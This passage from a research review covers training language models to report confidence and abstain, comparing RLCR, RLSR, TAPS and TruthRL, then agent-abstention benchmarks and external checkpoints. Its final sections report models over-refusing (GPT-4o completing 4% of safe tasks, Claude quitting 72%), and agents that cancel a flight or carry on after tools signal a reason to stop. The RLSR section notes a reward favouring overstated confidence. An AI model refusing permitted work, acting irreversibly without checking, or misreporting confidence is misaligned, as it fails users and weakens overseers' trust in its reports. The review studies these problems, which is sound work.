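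| Training data and method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, accuracy only, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| HotpotQA, accuracy only, classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
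| Mathematics, accuracy only, stated confidence | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, accuracy only, answer probability | 72.9% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mathematics, accuracy only, classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR made the model's previously useless stated confidence informative, with almost no loss of accuracy. On familiar questions, however, a score added after accuracy training ranked answers better than RLCR's stated confidence did. On HotpotQA, the better score came from answer probabilities, which were poorly calibrated but would be easy to recalibrate. On mathematics, it came from the classifier. RLCR's clearest advantage was on subjects it had not trained on, especially after HotpotQA training. Even there, its calibration error was at least 0.21, so a user could not treat the stated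 confidence as the probability that an answer was correct.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the accuracy-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

To teach the model to write better analyses, Damani and colleagues had it imitate 500 by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, before RLCR. Its AUROC on mathematics rose to 0.78, level with the classifier, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

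The gain in ranking was smaller for other models. On HotpotQA, OLMo 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.51 after accuracy training and 0.58 after RLCR, while Qwen3 8B rose from 0.53 to 0.58. On other subjects, Qwen3 8B rose from 0.62 to 0.71.

RLCR was also compared with a model that earned half a point for saying "I don't know". RLCR had the higher AUROC on HotpotQA, 0.69 against 0.61, but this result is less informative than it looks. The other model was told never to abstain and then asked to report its confidence, which it had not been trained to do. The test did not measure which questions that model would have refused.

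### Training on the risk–coverage curve itself

A developer who cares mainly about how confidence scores rank answers can reward that ranking directly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with RLSR, whose reward comes from the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

A wrong answer adds to AURC at every coverage level where the system releases it. If the most confident of four answers is wrong, it makes up all of the released answers at the lowest coverage level, then a half, a third and a quarter as coverage rises. If the least confident answer is wrong, it adds to AURC only at full coverage.

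| Answer | Weight of an error |
|---|---|
| Least confident | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Third most confident | 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58 |
| Second most confident | 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 1.08 |
| Most confident | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 |

AURC is the sum of the weights of the wrong answers, divided by the number of answers. If only the second most confident of four answers is wrong, AURC is 1.08/4, or 0.27.

Luo and colleagues reward a right answer by its weight and penalise a wrong answer by its weight. If they only penalised errors, every right answer would get zero reward, whatever its confidence. The weights always add up to the number of answers, so the total reward is still highest when AURC is lowest.

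The weights depend on an answer's rank among all answers, which a small batch is not enough to determine. RLSR approximates this rank by sampling 32 responses to each of 48 questions and ranking all 1,536 together. Ranking over 16 questions instead barely changed AURC on familiar questions (0.45 against 0.44) but worsened it from 0.41 to 0.48 on other subjects.

However, each response receives only its own reward, which creates an incentive that the total reward does not. A response with probability *p* of being right receives (2*p* − 1) times its weight on average. If two responses with 95% and 60% chances of being right compete for the top two places among four, the 60% response averages 0.42 in first place and 0.22 in second. Its own reward therefore favours reporting the highest confidence, although the two responses receive more in total when the 95% response is first (2.09 against 1.39).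 In general, the reward for a single response favours maximum confidence whenever *p* is above one half and minimum confidence whenever it is below, whereas RLCR's reward favours a different reported confidence for every value of *p*.

In practice, RLSR still ranked answers better than RLCR. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B after training on HotpotQA, using the model's stated confidence.

| Training | AURC, HotpotQA | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage | AURC, other subjects | Accuracy at 10% coverage, other subjects |
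|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.44 | 59.1% |
| Accuracy only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.47 | 52.6% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.46 | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.41 | 62.0% |

The methods had similar accuracy at full coverage, so most of RLSR's gain must come from ranking its answers better by confidence. On questions where all three trained models were right or all three were wrong, RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones. RLCR's averages were 0.45 and 0.39, and the accuracy-trained model's were 1.00 and 0.98. After training on mathematics, the differences were smaller. AURC on familiar problems was 0.24 for RLSR, 0.26 for RLCR and 0.28 for accuracy training, and on other subjects 0.45, 0.47 and 0.53.

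The comparison probably makes RLSR look better than it is, for two reasons. First, RLCR did worse than the untrained model on unfamiliar subjects, but in the original study it ranked answers on such subjects much better than the untrained model did, so this run of RLCR may have been a weak one. Second, the accuracy-trained model's stated confidence is an easy baseline to beat because it is nearly constant. However, Luo and colleagues repeated the test with other confidence scores, and RLSR had the best or joint-best AURC with each one.

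### A good order still needs a threshold

RLSR's reward depends only on rank, so its stated confidences need not match its accuracy. On HotpotQA its ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for RLCR. A developer therefore has to set the abstention threshold on labelled questions.

Luo and colleagues tested abstention based on reported confidence using MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. They used about half of the questions to choose a confidence threshold for each model and the rest to test it. The models trained on HotpotQA got 57–59% right when they answered every question.

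| Training | Threshold | Test coverage | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | None reached the target | – | – |
| RLCR | 0.95 | 1.4% | 72.2% |
| RLSR | 1.0 | 3.0% | 78.9% |

These percentages correspond to 13 right answers out of 18 for RLCR and 30 out of 38 for RLSR. Samples this small can't show whether either model's true accuracy at its threshold is above or below 75%. RLSR's threshold is also the highest possible, so a hospital that needed 90% accuracy would have no stricter setting to choose. But only 3% of RLSR's answers had a confidence of 1, so the model had not learned to report full confidence whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

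### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

All of this assumes that the confidence a model states can reflect its chance of being right. In models not trained to report confidence, the two are only weakly related. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each. After choosing an option, each model was shown its answer again and rated it on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". The table compares the AUROC of these ratings with the AUROC of the probability the model gave to its chosen option.

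| Model | Stated confidence | Option probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Recalibration reduced the ECE of the stated ratings from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.03, but it did not improve their poor ranking of answers.

The models nevertheless seemed to act on whatever the ratings measure. When Kumaran and colleagues asked the same questions with an option to abstain, the earlier ratings helped predict which questions each model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the option probabilities. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, although every question had a correct option. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, only slightly above the 63.7% it reached when it answered all of them.

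Kumaran and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in Gemma that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence answers, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered differed much less, at 59.2% and 53.7% respectively. Gemma's internal confidence thus controls whether it abstains, but is a weak indicator of whether its answers are correct.

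This weakness appears in the models' internal activity as well as in their stated confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues trained a linear predictor on Gemma's internal activity just before it answered, the predictor detected right answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. If a model lacks information about whether its answer is right, rewarding honest reports can't supply it. But these models had to answer without reasoning, and recalling obscure facts may be an especially hard case. The RLCR model, which reasoned first and was often given the relevant text, reached an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA.

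Training can change how much confidence a model states. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident models, while RLCR's reward produced well-calibrated ones on BigMath. They also designed rewards that keep honesty optimal but penalise overstatement more than understatement, or the reverse, and the models' average confidence mostly shifted as intended. However, average confidence is weak evidence about abstention because it does not measure how well a model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

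### Abstaining during the reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it reaches an answer that the system then withholds. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let the system stop earlier. At each token, the system estimates the value of continuing (the chance that the final answer will be right, given the reasoning so far) and abstains if this value is below the reward for abstaining. For example, if the reward for abstaining is 0.3 and a mistake in the reasoning lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.2, the system stops.

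The confidence estimate comes from a small two-layer network that takes the language model's internal state as input and is trained on whether the model's complete responses were correct. The language model doesn't change, so this is post-hoc selection, even though it happens before the model generates an answer.

Davidov and colleagues proved that, with exact values, the rule's average reward is never lower than that of finishing every response, but the rule can still stop too soon. Suppose abstaining gives a reward of 0.3, and the next step has a 30% chance of raising the probability of success to 0.9 and a 70% chance of lowering it to zero. The current value is 0.27, which is less than 0.3, so the rule abstains. Taking one more step and abstaining only if it fails would give an average reward of 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48.

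Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, got 16% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench right when it always answered. When the system abstained on 90% of problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other abstention methods tested. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. At that abstention rate, stopping part-way through the reasoning also saved 92–95% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone.

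## Whether abstention training beats accuracy training with a threshold

TruthRL lowered Llama 3.1 8B's selective risk, but it also made the model refuse far more questions, and a confidence threshold on the untrained model would probably have lowered the risk too. The fair test is to compare them at matched coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for three abstention-trained methods in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*.

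### Why single scores mislead

Zhang and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first does better when scored on the share of all questions answered wrongly (0.05% against 8%), but the second does better on the share answered correctly (72% against about 5%). Neither score shows which model is better at choosing which questions to answer, because the second might also be right 99% of the time on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

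Each of these scores implies a penalty for abstaining. Accuracy counts an abstention as an error (a penalty of 1), while the share of errors counts it as a right answer (a penalty of 0). Accuracy minus the share of errors, another common score, sets the penalty at 1/2.

An abstention-trained model answers a fixed share of questions, so Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold at which the accuracy-trained model gave the same number of answers, then compared the error rates among the answers each model gave.

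### Answering better and withholding better

At a fixed coverage, a method can lower selective risk by giving better answers or by making better choices about which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate these two effects by comparing the system's response to each question with the starting model's answer.

Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, the system withholds 30 answers, and the starting model had been wrong on 24 of those questions. On the other 70, training has corrected some answers and spoiled others, for a net gain of 4. That leaves 40 − 24 − 4 = 12 errors in 70 answers, a selective risk of 17.1%. In general, if *c* is the coverage and *r*₀ the starting model's error rate,

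$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here *G*ₐₙₛ is the net number of corrections per released answer (4/70), and *G*_dis is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong (24/30, or 80%). The three terms in the example are 0.571, 0.057 and 0.343. Without the 4 corrections, 28 of the 30 answers the system withheld would have had to be wrong for it to reach the same risk.

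A threshold on the starting model leaves its answers unchanged, so *G*ₐₙₛ is zero and only *G*_dis can help. The table shows *G*_dis averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, with every method compared at TruthRL's coverage. The figure for random choice is calculated from the starting models' error rates.

| How the system chooses what to withhold | Withheld questions that the starting model got wrong |
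|---|---|
| At random | 55% |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 59% |
| The model's own verdict on whether its answer is true | 75% |
| Semantic entropy | 85% |
| TruthRL | 84% |

Semantic entropy is computed by sampling more responses to the same question (ten in this study), grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups. Semantic entropy on the untrained model did as well as TruthRL. Word probabilities were barely better than chance, so comparing TruthRL only with them would have made it look far better at abstaining.

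TruthRL still had a lower selective risk, averaging 26.9% compared with 31.3% for semantic entropy, because it gave better answers. Its *G*ₐₙₛ was positive in all nine model and dataset combinations and averaged 5.1 percentage points. Feng and colleagues had found a similar result in image classifiers.

The arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't separate the two abilities completely. In *G*_dis, each refusal is scored by the starting model's answer, so if training taught the model a fact and it then refused the question, the refusal would still count as good.

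### Accuracy first, then a threshold

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, ordinary accuracy training should provide it too. Zhang and colleagues trained each model by reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then set a threshold on a separate confidence score. They call this approach TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The confidence score that performed best overall came from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is right.

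The experiments used Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, UCPO and three versions of TruthRL, each with a different reward for abstaining. All the methods started from the same models and trained on the same questions. Each row of the table shows average selective risk at the coverage of the method compared with TAPS.

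| Rival | Rival's risk | Untrained model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, three rewards | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS had the lower risk in 8 of 9 comparisons with R-Tuning, 17 of 27 with TruthRL and all 9 with UCPO. On average, R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on a model with no further training. UCPO may not have been trained well here, since half of its 9.4-point deficit comes from PopQA on the two Qwen models, where it got 61% and 72% of its answers wrong.

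The comparison with TruthRL is much closer. TAPS beat TruthRL in all nine comparisons on Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model, by an average of 5.1 points. On the other two models it won 8 of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. When TAPS used semantic entropy instead of a probe, its overall lead fell from 1.5 points to 0.2. These results show that accuracy training with a good threshold can match TruthRL, but they are weak evidence that it is generally better.

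Coverage is easier to control with TAPS, because a developer can change it by moving the threshold. Retraining TruthRL with a reward for abstaining of −0.5, 0 or +0.5 changed its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine settings. In a separate test, Qwen2.5 answered nearly everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as an error. Raising that reward to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases made little difference. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would explain this, but Zhang and colleagues did not test RLEC, which omits that step.

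Zhang and colleagues also tried putting a threshold on top of TruthRL, using a probe fitted to the answers that the TruthRL-trained Qwen3 8B gave. On TriviaQA, this combination performed about as well as TAPS. On the other two datasets, it was sometimes better at low coverage, while TAPS was better near TruthRL's normal coverage. Abstention training may therefore help very cautious users. However, the threshold can only remove answers, so it can't recover any that were lost when TruthRL abstained.

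### How accuracy training affects confidence

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but it sometimes made the model's confidence signals worse at ranking answers. The decline was largest on Llama, where AUROC often fell substantially for word probabilities, the model's assessment of its own answer, and semantic entropy.

Accuracy training may make semantic entropy less useful because it favors always giving the most likely answer. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to "Lyon" and 40% to "Paris", and these probabilities are correct. If it samples answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always says "Lyon", it is right 60% of the time, so training pushes it towards doing that. Ten samples will then agree, just as they would on a question where the model is 99% sure, so semantic entropy can no longer be used to tell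 the two questions apart.

The model's internal state may still differ between the two questions. After accuracy training, Zhang and colleagues fitted a new probe to the model's internal state, using labelled answers from the trained model. The probe could therefore adapt to any changes from training, and its AUROC stayed comparatively stable.

Higher accuracy can also make up for worse ranking of answers by confidence. Accuracy training improved AURC in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score, including many in which AUROC fell.

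### Training only the selector

Terven and colleagues tested both approaches on a somewhat larger model, Qwen3 14B. In one set of experiments, they trained the model itself to answer or abstain. In the other, they left the model unchanged and trained a copy of it to judge whether a proposed answer was right. They trained this selector on 8,000 labelled answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

The baseline was a filter that asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the result on 500 other questions. Both methods judged the same answers, so any difference came from which answers they withheld. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the learned selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%.

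The averages combine two different results. At a threshold of 0.65, the selector and the filter had nearly equal coverage, about 41% and 40%, but selective risk was 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for the filter. This nearly matched comparison clearly favours the selector. At 0.85, the filter released only 2 of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 20.9% of them with a risk of 11.3%. Almost all of the gain in coverage came from this threshold.

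The selector improved results because it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78. Having more labels does not explain the improvement, since results hardly changed when Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels to recalibrate the original confidence score.

The experiments that trained the model itself were inconclusive. Terven and colleagues tested three changes to the reinforcement learning: comparing eight responses at a time instead of four, training on each question at several thresholds, and tying the penalty to the threshold in the prompt. The changes raised the average score by 0.008, 0.010 and 0.036 points per question, respectively, but all three confidence intervals included zero, and each change raised the score in some training runs and lowered it in others. The best of these models scored 0.009 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.024 for the filter and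 0.042 for the selector.

This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because the training was short. Each run used 504 questions and about 12,000 sampled responses on a single small machine, while each of Zhang and colleagues' TriviaQA runs used about 400,000 responses.

The selector's average score was negative on one version of Natural Questions, NQ-Open, where it averaged −0.012 and the filter averaged −0.031. At the 0.65 threshold, 45.7% of the selector's answers on NQ-Open were wrong.

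### Limits of the two studies

Grading errors could account for part of the loss on NQ-Open. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched a listed answer. They reviewed 150 responses, with ChatGPT proposing labels and a person checking them. Of the 62 responses that automatic grading had marked wrong, the reviewer judged 40 right. The sample was not representative, so the overall rate of such errors is unknown. Correcting only the reviewed responses raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.006, so the selector could be slightly better or slightly worse than always abstaining.

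Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the grader. It agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 responses. Of the 27 disagreements, 25 were correct answers that the grader had marked wrong, so the true risks are probably somewhat lower than the published ones. Agreement was similar for untrained, accuracy-trained and abstention-trained models, so the comparison between methods should be less affected.

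Both studies tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on short factual questions, without documents or search. Models of this size lack many of the facts, so they produce many wrong answers to detect. Neither study tested a much larger model, which could have a different balance between answering and withholding. Zhang and colleagues also trained and tested each system on questions from the same dataset, an advantage that Terven and colleagues' selector did not have on NQ-Open.

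### What a trained ranking score would have to beat

Neither study tested RLCR or RLSR, so they don't show whether training a model's confidence report is worthwhile. RLSR should have the best chance of improving on a threshold because it rewards the ranking directly. To show a benefit, it would have to beat an accuracy-trained model paired with the best score a developer could add after training, such as a newly fitted probe or a measure of agreement between samples.

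Luo and colleagues came closest to running this test. They gave the accuracy-trained Qwen2.5 7B a confidence score based on self-consistency, the share of eight responses that agree with the model's answer. They also trained a version of RLSR that used agreement as its confidence score.

| Training on HotpotQA | Confidence score | AURC, HotpotQA | AURC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.47 |
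| RLSR | Stated confidence | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy only | Agreement of eight responses | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| RLSR | Agreement of eight responses | 0.35 | 0.37 |

RLSR has a large advantage over the accuracy-trained model when both use stated confidence. When the accuracy-trained model instead uses agreement among eight responses to each question, it does better on both sets of questions than RLSR with stated confidence, which needs only one response. When both models use agreement, RLSR leads by only 0.02 and 0.01. These leads could be due to chance, because the standard deviation between repeated evaluations in the same study, using stated confidence, was about 0.01.

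Luo and colleagues did not test a probe, which would remove RLSR's compute advantage because it would need only one response per question. No published study appears to have compared RLSR with an accuracy-trained model combined with a newly fitted probe.

### Agents that must stop before acting

The case for training abstention into the model is strongest for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Several models cancelled the flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A threshold applied to the agent's final message would not have prevented the cancellation.

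Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline the other, which has a small change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of 17 models available by spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and abstained on 59.1% of those they should have declined.

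Two findings suggest that accuracy training alone won't fix failures to abstain. First, a model that completed one task in a pair was no more likely to abstain correctly on the other (the average correlation was −0.10). Second, on tasks that revealed the reason to stop only after the agent had started work, the agent had received that information from a tool and carried on anyway in 74% of failures. Training agents to act on such information could plausibly help.

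However, an external check can also stop an agent in time. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, placed a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Before each action, the checkpoint verifies that all required details are present and that the current state is confirmed, and a separate model checks whether the user has approved the action. Across seven models, this blocked 88–91% of hazardous actions and let the agents complete 75–92% of safe tasks.

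Instructions in the prompt were less dependable. They raised the share of hazardous actions that GPT-4o avoided from 53% to 83%, but cut the share of safe tasks it completed from 79% to 4%. With GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models, the same instructions raised both figures. The checkpoint's results probably overstate its performance, because the test used only the three kinds of hazard it was built to detect and included only 24 safe tasks.

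An earlier test of prompting seemed more encouraging. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told 12 models to quit whenever they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, but the model quit 72% of the tasks. All 144 scenarios had incomplete instructions and involved some risk, so the test could not measure how often the models would quit ordinary tasks they should finish.

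A checkpoint still can't do everything a well-trained agent could. It can stop an agent from cancelling a flight, but the agent has to think of looking for a free seat first. Someone also has to specify in advance what each tool requires, which becomes difficult when an agent has hundreds of tools. Training could in principle teach an agent to gather the missing information before it takes a step it can't undo. None of these three studies trained an agent to do this, so there is no result yet to compare with an accuracy-trained agent behind a checkpoint.
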